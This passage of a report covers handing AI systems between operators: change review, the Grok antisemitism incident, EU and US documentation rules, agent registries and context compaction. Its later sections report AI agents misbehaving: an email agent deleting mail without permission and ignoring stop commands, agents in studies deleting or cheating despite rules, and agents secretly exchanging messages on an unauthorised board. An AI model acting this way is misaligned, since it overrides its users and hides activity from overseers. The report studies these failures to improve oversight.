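The five kinds of change in the US rule do not include staffing changes. Read literally, the rule would have required Nypro to review the installation of the pipe but not the decision to run the department without a works engineer. In a 2009 memorandum to its regional offices, OSHA said that employers should also review reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts if these could affect process safety. The memorandum interprets the rule but does not change its text.

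A standard condition of British nuclear site licences requires the operator to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide.

Organisational changes are harder to review than changes to equipment. Mundy, who leads a process safety team at BP, writes that chemical companies still do not manage them consistently. People can resign at any time, and nobody can measure competence as easily as the thickness of a pipe. A company cannot reject a resignation, but it can decide what has to happen before the person's last day and who may approve which changes afterwards. For example, when the insurer's first operator resigned, the head of claims operations could have frozen the payment cap until the successor had explained the reason for it.

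### Reviewing the request to lift the cap

Suppose the insurer's new operator had needed approval to remove the cap. The form below follows the US rule, with an added first question about why the existing setting was chosen. Someone outside the claims team reviews the form, using the decision record and the safety case. On busy days, up to 400 claims an hour are waiting for payment. The figures are invented.

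| Question | Operator's answer | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there a cap? | Unknown, probably a leftover | The fraud check misses more fraud when rushed |
| What is the technical basis for the change? | The system misses its daily target on busy days | True, but the target also counts fraudulent claims as closed |
| What could it harm? | Nothing | The check missed 11% of fraudulent claims at 300 an hour, and nobody has tested 400. Reviewers would have six minutes for each flagged claim and need ten |
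| Which procedures would change? | None | The runbook tells operators to restore the cap of 200 |
| How long would it last? | Permanently | A trial could answer the question in a few weeks |
| Who must approve it? | The operator | The head of claims operations |

The reviewer rejects the request but offers another way to reduce the backlog. The operator may repeat the trial on settled claims at 250 an hour. If the check misses no more than 5% of the fraud, the insurer can hire a third reviewer and run at 250 an hour for four weeks, with a weekly audit. The cap then returns to 200 automatically unless the head of claims operations approves the higher figure. An expiry date matters because temporary changes tend to become permanent. Mundy recommends counting the temporary changes that are past their expiry date.

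The first row matters most here. By answering "unknown", the operator admits to not understanding the setting, which gives someone else a chance to supply the reason. If the decision record were missing, the reviewer would not know the reason either and should require the trial before approving anything. But a reviewer in a hurry could accept "probably a leftover" and sign, and the insurer would make the same fraudulent payments despite having a complete form.

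### Approving model changes in advance

A team may retrain a model every month, whereas a cap may stay the same for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to deal with frequent changes in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

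Under the FDA's final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, such a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The manufacturer can then make any change that fits the plan and passes the tests. Any other significant change needs a new application.

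The insurer could adopt a plan like this for its fraud model. The claims team could retrain the model every three months on recent home and motor claims. A new version could go live only if it missed no more than 4% of fraudulent claims at 200 an hour, on a test set not used for training, and flagged no more than ten claims for every 200 paid. The second limit protects the reviewers' time. The plan would not permit any change to the cap.

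These plans suit a change of operators well, because the people who know the system set the limits while they are still there. The successor can then retrain the model safely without rediscovering the problem with the reviewers. Each limit, like the cap, needs a reason written beside it. The plan also needs an expiry date, because new claims will gradually diverge from the original test claims. The FDA's guidance is too recent for anyone to know whether devices with such plans cause fewer problems than those without.

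### Grok's retired instructions

A change can alter an AI system's behaviour even if nobody touches the model. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a public apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. The update was live for about 16 hours.

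xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the effect. This was a small reconstitution, and they had to do it while the whole world was watching.

Like Knight Capital, the company left something it had retired where a later change could start it again. A review of the upstream code might have caught the problem if the reviewer had known that Grok depended on the code and that the old instructions were still there. It would have been safer to delete the instructions when the company stopped using them and keep a copy, with the reason for retiring them, somewhere the bot could not read. Running the same few hundred posts through Grok before and after the update would have been a useful check even if nobody knew about the old instructions.

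This is xAI's own explanation, which outsiders have not been able to verify, and it may be incomplete. Days earlier, the company had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line after the scandal. If the line contributed, part of the problem was a deliberate change whose effects xAI had not tested well enough. Change review would have been relevant whether or not the line contributed.

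### Where AI differs from a plant

A nuclear operator decides when to replace a steam generator, but an insurer that rents an AI model may not control when the model changes, because the supplier can update it for all its customers at once. The insurer would be wise to ask for a fixed version, which many suppliers offer. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only gives the insurer time to test the replacement before the supplier's deadline.

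A model supplier also has little in common with a responsible designer. ONR expects nuclear operators to have contracts that oblige responsible designers to maintain their knowledge and let the operator inspect it. An insurer that is one of a supplier's many thousands of customers is unlikely to get such terms. The insurer can still keep its own record of how the current version of the model behaves on its claims, which the supplier could not provide.

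No drawing specifies what a trained model has learned. Under the US rule, an engineer can decide whether a new pump is a replacement in kind by comparing it with the specification. A new version of a language model may accept the same inputs, cost the same and score higher on public tests, yet handle long claims files differently. Nobody can confirm from the documents that the two versions are equivalent for the insurer's purposes. Operators should therefore treat every new model version as a change, even if the supplier calls it a minor improvement.

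The specification for the motor control centres omitted the switching time, but the start-up test included emergency switching, so it caught the fault before the plant relied on them. An AI operator can likewise turn each known failure mode into a test that runs before every change. At the insurer, one test would repeat the first operators' trial at 200 an hour. It would guard against that failure even if the new operator never read the decision record.

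### How much review is practical

Many software engineers would object that reviews designed for chemical plants are far too slow for AI. Suppose the insurer's team makes 20 changes a week to instructions, settings and models, and each review takes two people three hours each. Reviews would then take 120 hours a week, the work of three full-time staff. Mundy acknowledges that slow reviews in his own industry can delay safety improvements and tempt people to go around the process.

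The usual reply is to match the review to the risk. Mundy wants the seniority of the approving manager to rise with the risk a change leaves, and ONR wants design authorities involved in proportion to a change's importance. If only one of the insurer's 20 weekly changes needed the full review, and the other 19 needed only an automatic test and a colleague's ten-minute check, the total would fall from 120 hours a week to about nine, a reasonable amount of time to spend on avoiding weeks of fraudulent payments.

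Grading has a serious weakness, however, because someone has to judge the risk before anyone has studied the change. Nypro's managers would have put their pipe in the lowest category, and the insurer's new operator would have put the cap there too. Whoever proposes a change should therefore not choose its category. Before they leave, the first operators should list the settings that always need a full review, such as anything that limits payments or decides which claims a person sees. Any setting that nobody can explain should also go on the list.

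Emergencies need separate treatment. Some chemical companies allow a shorter review for urgent changes, followed by a full one at the first opportunity. At the insurer, raising the cap can wait until morning, but any operator should be able to lower it or stop payments at once, since the worst likely result is that honest customers have to wait.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Twenty harmless edits to the intake agent's instructions could each pass their own check but together produce summaries that the fraud check clears too easily. Reviewing each edit more thoroughly might not help. A better protection is to compare the whole system every few months with the version the first operators tested, using the same claims.

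## What must be handed over by law?

US chemical companies must by law review and record changes, but most organisations that run AI systems decide for themselves what to record and who should get it. The main exceptions come from the European Union's AI Act and, in the United States, from guidance for banks, a rule on clinical software and federal agencies' terms for buying AI. All of these mainly cover what a developer owes a customer or a regulator.

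### Documents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Most of its documentation duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

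As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Separate duties on general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many companies build on, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to document them.

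| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Kept for | Kept up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities, and any outside body that certifies the system | Ten years after release (Article 18) | Yes |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation | Yes, as part of the technical documentation |
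| Automatic logs (Article 26) | The system generates them | Deployer, if it controls them | At least six months | Not applicable |
| Information on a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XII) | The model's developer | Companies that build the model into their own systems | The Act sets no period | Yes |

Annex IV covers design intent much better than a model card does. The provider must describe the system's purpose, what it is designed to optimise for, and the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made". The file must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, some trade-offs, and changes over the system's life. The reason for the insurer's payment cap would belong in this file.

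However, the provider writes the technical documentation for the authorities, and a deployer has no right to see it. The deployer receives the instructions for use, which must include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the maintenance it needs. The instructions need not include the reasons for design choices or the alternatives the provider rejected. A company that bought a high-risk system could therefore receive a limit like the insurer's cap without an explanation for it.

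Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone who replaces one of them must meet the same standard, which gives the deployer some reason to arrange a handover. But the Act contains no general duty for deployers to record why they chose their own settings. The logs may not help either, since a deployer can usually delete them after six months and a puzzling setting may be years old.

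Probably none of these requirements would apply to the insurer itself, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not the handling of home and motor claims.

Many inherited systems will also be exempt. The duties don't apply to a high-risk system already in use when they begin unless someone significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This spares companies from documenting thousands of old systems at once. But the builders of old systems are the most likely to have left, and the first successor to make a significant change may have to explain choices that nobody remembers.

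### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 comes closest to a handover duty in the Act. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, a bank might buy a tool for summarising customers' letters and start using it to decide who gets a loan. The bank would then have all of a provider's obligations, including those for technical documentation.

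The original provider must cooperate with the new one by supplying the necessary information and reasonable technical access. A provider that clearly rules out high-risk uses of its system beforehand is exempt from this duty, which the Act calls "the obligation to hand over the documentation". Trade secrets also remain protected. A cautious developer of general software has good reason to rule out such uses, so the duty may help fewer successors than it seems to.

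The duties in Article 25 also depend on what the new company does with the system, not on who ran it before. A deployer that passes an unmodified system to another deployer owes the new one nothing under this article. A provider whose shares are all sold to a buyer is still the same provider, even if all its engineers then resign.

The Act requires each EU country to set rules for keeping a bankrupt provider's technical documentation available to the authorities for the rest of the ten years. The provider's customers, who may still be running the system, get no equivalent right.

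### Information about general-purpose models

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, mostly technical facts such as acceptable uses, input formats and the type of training data. The list does not include known failure modes. Developers of open-source models are generally exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The insurer built its fraud model by fine-tuning an open-weight model, so it might get only the public model card.

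Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, also agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, and normally to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days. Both commitments would help a successor. A new team could, for example, ask again if its predecessors had lost the original answer.

There is little to report on enforcement. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, breaches will carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

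### The bank guidance that regulators replaced

For 15 years, American banks had a documentation standard that suits a successor better than anything in the AI Act. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under the guidance, as reproduced in FDIC (2024), documentation should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", as well as its limitations and key assumptions.

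Developers were supposed to keep the documents up to date as the model and its surroundings changed, partly so that operations could continue without interruption. Like Grudin, the guidance noted that people who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and it advised banks to provide incentives. It also called for each bank to keep an inventory of its models, with their purposes, any restrictions on use, the people responsible and how long each model should remain valid. If a bank used a vendor's model, it was supposed to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the contract ended or the vendor closed.

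On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced this guidance. A letter from the Federal Reserve lists SR 11-7 as superseded, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the FDIC's version as withdrawn. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a two-sentence paragraph on documentation, which says that adequate documentation supports risk management and can make continuity of operations more likely. The new guidance omits the unfamiliar-reader standard and the advice to keep documents current and to hold knowledge in-house in case a vendor leaves.

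Other parts of the text keep some of the old substance. The regulators still say that good development usually starts with a clear statement of purpose. They also want whoever validates a model to document its key design choices and assumptions, and banks to justify any changes they make to a vendor's model. A bank that followed all this would still record many of its reasons.

Banks don't have to do this, though. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow its guidance. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple fixed rules. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. If the insurer were a large bank, its fraud model might be covered, but its AI agents and the payment cap would not.

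The regulators justify the change by arguing that good practice depends on a bank's size and how it uses its models. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which is some evidence that small banks had been doing more than they needed to. It is unknown whether the old standard worked for successors, because examiners' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential.

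### What bank examiners now ask about AI agents

The OCC has since issued a framework that its examiners can use for the systems that the April guidance leaves out. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, sets out how to evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the regulator's new name for AI. It covers payments and fraud detection, among other uses, and one of its 16 components is documentation and auditability. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners are likely to pay closer attention to payment agents and to systems that release fraud holds. The insurer's systems broadly fit that description.

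The framework creates no new requirements. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers whether a bank has defined what each system may do and whether its records are good enough to reconstruct an AI's significant actions. Such records are more useful to an investigator than to someone taking over the system. At the insurer, they would show that the payment agent had paid 300 claims in an hour, but they would not have to show why the limit used to be 200.

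Examiners were already questioning banks about AI agents before the framework appeared. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report from October, cites unnamed sources who said US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The regulators declined to comment. The report is evidence of supervision but not of penalties, and none of the reported questions concerned a change of staff.

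State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and document lists for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that says it uses no AI may still have to produce its vendor inventory and records of recent platform changes, because a vendor can add AI in a routine update (PYMNTS, *Exam Prep*). A new operator would find those two records useful for the same reason.

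### Clinical software and the plan to repeal its model cards

American hospitals have had a more direct right to information. The health department's office for health information technology issued a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified health software to provide details of any predictive tool they supply as part of the product, including its purpose, intended patients, uses to avoid, known risks and how it was tested. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

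HTI-1 is unusually good at getting information to the people who need it. The software itself must let selected users open the information in plain language, so a newcomer with the right account can read it without finding a predecessor's files. Developers must keep the information up to date and generally have to retain their compliance records for ten years. The selected users must also be able to add to the information. A hospital could note, for instance, that a tool performs badly on its night shift, but the rule does not require this.

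The requirement to provide this information may soon end. On 29 December 2025 the office, now called ASTP/ONC, published a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove all of what it calls the AI "model card" requirements, and it took comments until 27 February 2026 (ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025)). The office's website still described HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026. If the office adopts it unchanged, the requirements will end on the day it publishes the final rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). HTI-5 would also remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria entirely, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

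Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that one of the office's reasons is a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The office is right that nobody has shown that these descriptions change what clinicians do. But the requirements had applied for less than a year when it proposed to drop them, which left little time to find out. The analyst who takes over a hospital's prediction tools may also need the information more than a clinician choosing a treatment does, and a test of clinical utility would not measure that benefit.

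Evidence on compliance is also limited. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* reports that the office is declining to review failures tied solely to HTI-1's deadline of 1 January 2026. The model card requirements took effect a year before that deadline, so this leniency may not cover them.

### Federal purchasing

In its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies that buy large language models to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so continuity is not its main purpose. The agency receives the documents as a customer, and the contract largely determines how long it can rely on them or demand new versions.

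An earlier memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, is more useful for a change of operators. To limit dependence on a single vendor, it suggests protections such as knowledge transfer and portable data and models. An agency that followed this advice could require a departing contractor to explain the system to the next one, but it would have to put that in the original contract, when the vendor still wants the business. Neither memorandum gives a later contractor a right of its own, and there is no good public evidence on how often agencies obtain useful cards or enforce such terms.

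### What an outgoing operator owes

None of these regimes requires an outgoing operator, as such, to inform an incoming one.

| Regime | Who must inform whom | What a later operator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Provider to authorities and deployer; sometimes original provider to new provider | Instructions for use, through the employer; help from the original provider if the employer becomes the provider |
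| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer to companies that build on the model | Current information, through the employer |
| US bank guidance | Nobody; it is not enforceable | Whatever the bank kept |
| HTI-1 (repeal proposed) | Developer to users of certified software | Access on screen, if the hospital selects them |
| Federal purchasing | Vendor to agency, under the contract | Whatever the agency obtained |

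The main reason is that these duties fall on organisations. When the insurer's first operators resign, the same company still owns the claims system, so legally there has been no transfer. British nuclear operators, by contrast, must control changes to their own staffing that may affect safety. None of the five regimes has an equivalent requirement.

A law that obliged employees to brief their successors would be hard to enforce, since people fall ill, get dismissed or leave on bad terms. It would be more practical to require the organisation to keep documents that someone new to the system could follow, as SR 11-7 recommended. The objection is that companies would treat this as another form to fill in, and Haddon-Cave's "paper safety" shows how little that can achieve. An examiner could reduce the risk by asking someone who had never worked on the system to use the file to explain one of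 its settings.

Meanwhile, an organisation can create the duty itself. If the insurer sold its claims business, the buyer could require the decision records, a list of known failure modes and three months in which to question the first operators. It could also hold back part of the price until its own staff had repeated the fraud trial at 200 claims an hour.

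## What happens when AI agents change owners or hand work to each other?

A buyer of the insurer's claims business would at least know that it came with four AI agents. But when the employee responsible for an agent resigns, the company may not notice that anything needs handing over, because the agent keeps running. An agent can also be the one receiving the work. When it resumes a long job or takes one over from another agent, it may have only a summary or a file of notes to work from.

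### Named owners and automatic reassignment

Companies try to prevent ownerless agents with a registry, which lists every agent and names the people responsible for it. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for example, gives each agent an identity, much like an employee's account, and Microsoft's documentation describes three roles.

| Role | Usually | Compulsory? | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A developer or IT administrator | No | Change settings and credentials; name other owners and sponsors; disable, delete and restore the agent's identity |
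| Sponsor | A product manager or team leader who knows what the agent is for | Yes, at least one | Decide whether the company still needs the agent; request access for it; disable or delete it; change its sponsors |
| Manager | Someone above the agent in the company hierarchy | No | Request access for the agent's user account |

The division between sponsor and owner resembles Petersen's advice to give every system a business owner and a technical owner, but only the sponsor, who fills the business role, is required. A company could therefore register a payment agent with a sponsor who can stop it but no owner who understands its settings.

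Microsoft's pages differ on what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says the software automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Microsoft's instructions for administrators instead list this transfer as a task to add to a workflow for departing staff, along with emails to the manager and any co-sponsors. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows the agents change hands silently. Simform, a consultancy, takes the instructions to mean that nothing transfers unless an administrator has added the task and the leaver's record names a manager. A company that relies on this feature should first test it with a dummy account.

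Even a successful transfer gives an agent a new sponsor without giving that sponsor the information needed to do the job. If the sponsor of the insurer's payment agent resigned, the head of claims operations would receive an email and the power to switch the agent off, but no explanation of the cap. Microsoft also lets a company name a group as sponsor. This helps if the remaining members remember what the agent is for, but each may assume that someone else is looking after it. A registry would help a successor more if every entry linked to the agent's decision records and the new sponsor had to explain the agent's purpose before accepting the role.

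### Agents that have stopped running

Many companies seem to have agents that nobody is using. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reports on a 12-week study in which the security vendor Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These dormant agents still had their credentials and connections to company systems, and an outsider could have started about a quarter of them by sending an unsigned request.

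These figures describe one vendor's customers, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the problem. An inactive agent also isn't necessarily abandoned. An agent that runs once a quarter will have been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, because a quarterly agent would never be idle that long, although an annual one would. Arrakis's chief executive says that in most companies nobody owns an unused agent, but the published figures don't measure ownership.

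Deleting all idle agents would be risky because other software may depend on them. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an essay from a compliance-software vendor, describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer record up to date and a renewal system that reads it every Monday. Nobody has written down the connection. If someone deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps working but sends quotes based on old information.

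The essay recommends that a retirement record include the time the company disabled the agent's identity and the time anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, something is still using the agent's access, perhaps through a credential that several programs share. The essay also suggests naming an owner and a review date on the agent's first day, when both are easy to establish. This advice comes from a company that sells such a registry, but the two times are easy to compare.

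### What the makers of agents disclose

A company that buys an agent may have little information to pass on. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agent products. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and most of these gaps were in safety. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the others. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four products.

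Nearly all the products run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, but the system cards for those models do not cover the tools and permissions the products add. Information was also often missing about how an agent deals with other systems, such as whether it identifies itself as an AI and which technical standards it supports.

Staufer and colleagues used public sources from before 2026, so paying customers may receive more documents. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments, so some of the blanks may reflect documents that exist but that nobody pointed out.

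### What documents about single agents leave out

Even with a good document for each of the insurer's four agents, a successor might not know which agents rely on which outputs. The fraud check obviously reads the intake agent's summaries, but the payout agent might also read them for the repair estimate. Someone who shortened the summaries to speed up the fraud check could then cause wrong payments. Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent that had its own credentials. The first agent then receives results based on data it has no permission to read, so a successor could not find the connection in a list of its permissions.

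The documents could also omit that all four agents share the target of closing claims, so summaries that hid fraud would not lower any agent's score. If the insurer instead tuned the fraud check to miss as little fraud as possible, such summaries would worsen the check's results, and somebody would probably investigate.

Compensating behaviour, in which one part of a system makes up for a fault in another, is the hardest of these to discover. Suppose the intake agent leaves a 10% tax out of repair estimates, and the first operators had the payout agent add 10% to make up for it. Customers receive the right amount. Two years later, a new operator notices the missing tax and corrects the intake agent. The intake agent now passes all its tests and the payout agent has not changed, but the insurer overpays every repair claim by 10%. People can compensate in the same way. Reviewers may have learned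 that the intake agent often gets dates wrong and started checking them without telling the operators.

An interaction record would put this information in one place. The entries here are invented.

| Link | What passes along it | What the receiver relies on | Known joint failure or compensation | Before changing either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent to fraud check | A summary of the claim | The summary keeps any contradictions in the customer's account | Tidier summaries get more fraud past the check | Run saved claims through both agents together |
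| Intake agent to payout agent | The repair estimate | The estimate excludes tax | The payout agent adds 10% for tax | Compare 50 payouts with the repair bills |
| Fraud check to payment agent | Cleared claims | The check clears at most 200 claims an hour | The payment cap slows the check | Repeat the fraud trial at the new speed |
| Fraud check to reviewers | Flagged claims | Reviewers have ten minutes for each | Reviewers correct wrong dates | Recalculate the time per claim |
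| All four agents | A daily target for closed claims | The target reflects the insurer's goal | The target also counts fraudulent claims | Audit missed fraud before and after |

Each link also needs an owner, because a connection between two teams' agents can easily end up with no one responsible for it. Four agents have six possible pairs, but 20 have 190, so a larger company should record only the links it uses. It could compile a first list from access logs covering at least three months, to include quarterly jobs. The logs would show that the payout agent reads the repair estimate but not that it corrects for missing tax, so the operators would have to add that themselves. The interaction record is only a proposal, and there is no good evidence yet on whether successors would use one.

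A handover document would also omit links that the operators do not know about. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published an investigation of about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to run in isolation. Help Net Security reports that the agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No handover document could have listed that board, so operators also have to monitor what their agents send and receive.

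### How an agent resumes work

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A job that lasts for hours can produce more text than fits. The software around the model has three common ways of carrying the work on:

- A summary. When the window is nearly full, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.
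- A progress file. The agent saves its notes or finished work to disk and reads them when it resumes.
- A context file. Somebody writes down background and instructions, and the software loads this text at the start of every session. Programmers usually call the file AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

After compaction, the agent is much like a new operator with a short handover note. A rule that a user stated only in conversation is lost unless the summary repeats it.

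In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to her inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In her account, quoted on Willison's blog, "it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails and kept going while she sent three commands to stop within about two minutes.

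*Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database attributes the explanation to Yue herself. It may be incomplete, because a lost instruction would explain why the agent started without permission but not why it kept going after she told it to stop.

### How summaries lose constraints

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the first part of the incident. They gave an inbox and the same kind of instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

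The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is good evidence that losing the instruction mattered. But the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, so giving an agent a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

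Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different constraints in long conversations and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. Two simple methods that don't use a language model to summarize kept almost none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the conditions. Constraints survived more often in shorter conversations, and calling a constraint important helped only somewhat.

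Keeping the constraints in a separate list worked much better. The researchers had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into the list, and add the list to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived. The researchers also tested whether a model would respect a constraint when given two possible actions. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Human operators could likewise copy constraints word for word from one handover note to the next.

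More capable models seem to lose less when they summarize a session, but they still lose important instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints the programmers had given. They dropped only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

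The insurer could lose its payment cap this way even if its staff stayed the same. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up the claims system overnight without touching the cap. After a few summaries, the agent may still have the goal but not the restriction. Like the new operator, it would then find a setting that slows payments for no apparent reason.

Losses accumulate over a long job. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

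However, the agents that cheated in this experiment had started before the first summary, so the loss of the rules did not cause the cheating. An agent that was already cheating may also have been less likely to repeat the rules. For the programmers' sessions, the researchers checked only the summaries, not what the agents did next.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their context early or late, so an operator who watched only the results would not have known that the rules were missing.

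Giving the agent access to the full history did not improve the results either. Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On a test of reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Do context files improve an agent's work?

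A context file protects a rule from compaction as long as the software keeps loading the original text. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that more than 60,000 public software projects have such a file. They tested whether the files help, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

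| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the project's developers | 138, from 12 less-known projects | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up to +19% |
| Written by an AI agent | The same 138 | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by an AI agent | 300, from 11 popular projects | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |

Judging by the p-values, all three changes in success could easily be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular installation tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. But descriptions of how a project is organised, which agent makers recommend, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that an agent could not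 find elsewhere in the project.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models, in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 59% and 57%. With so few tasks, the study would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents mostly lacked engineering skill, not information. Khatri reports that an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that context files made agents work faster and produce less text.

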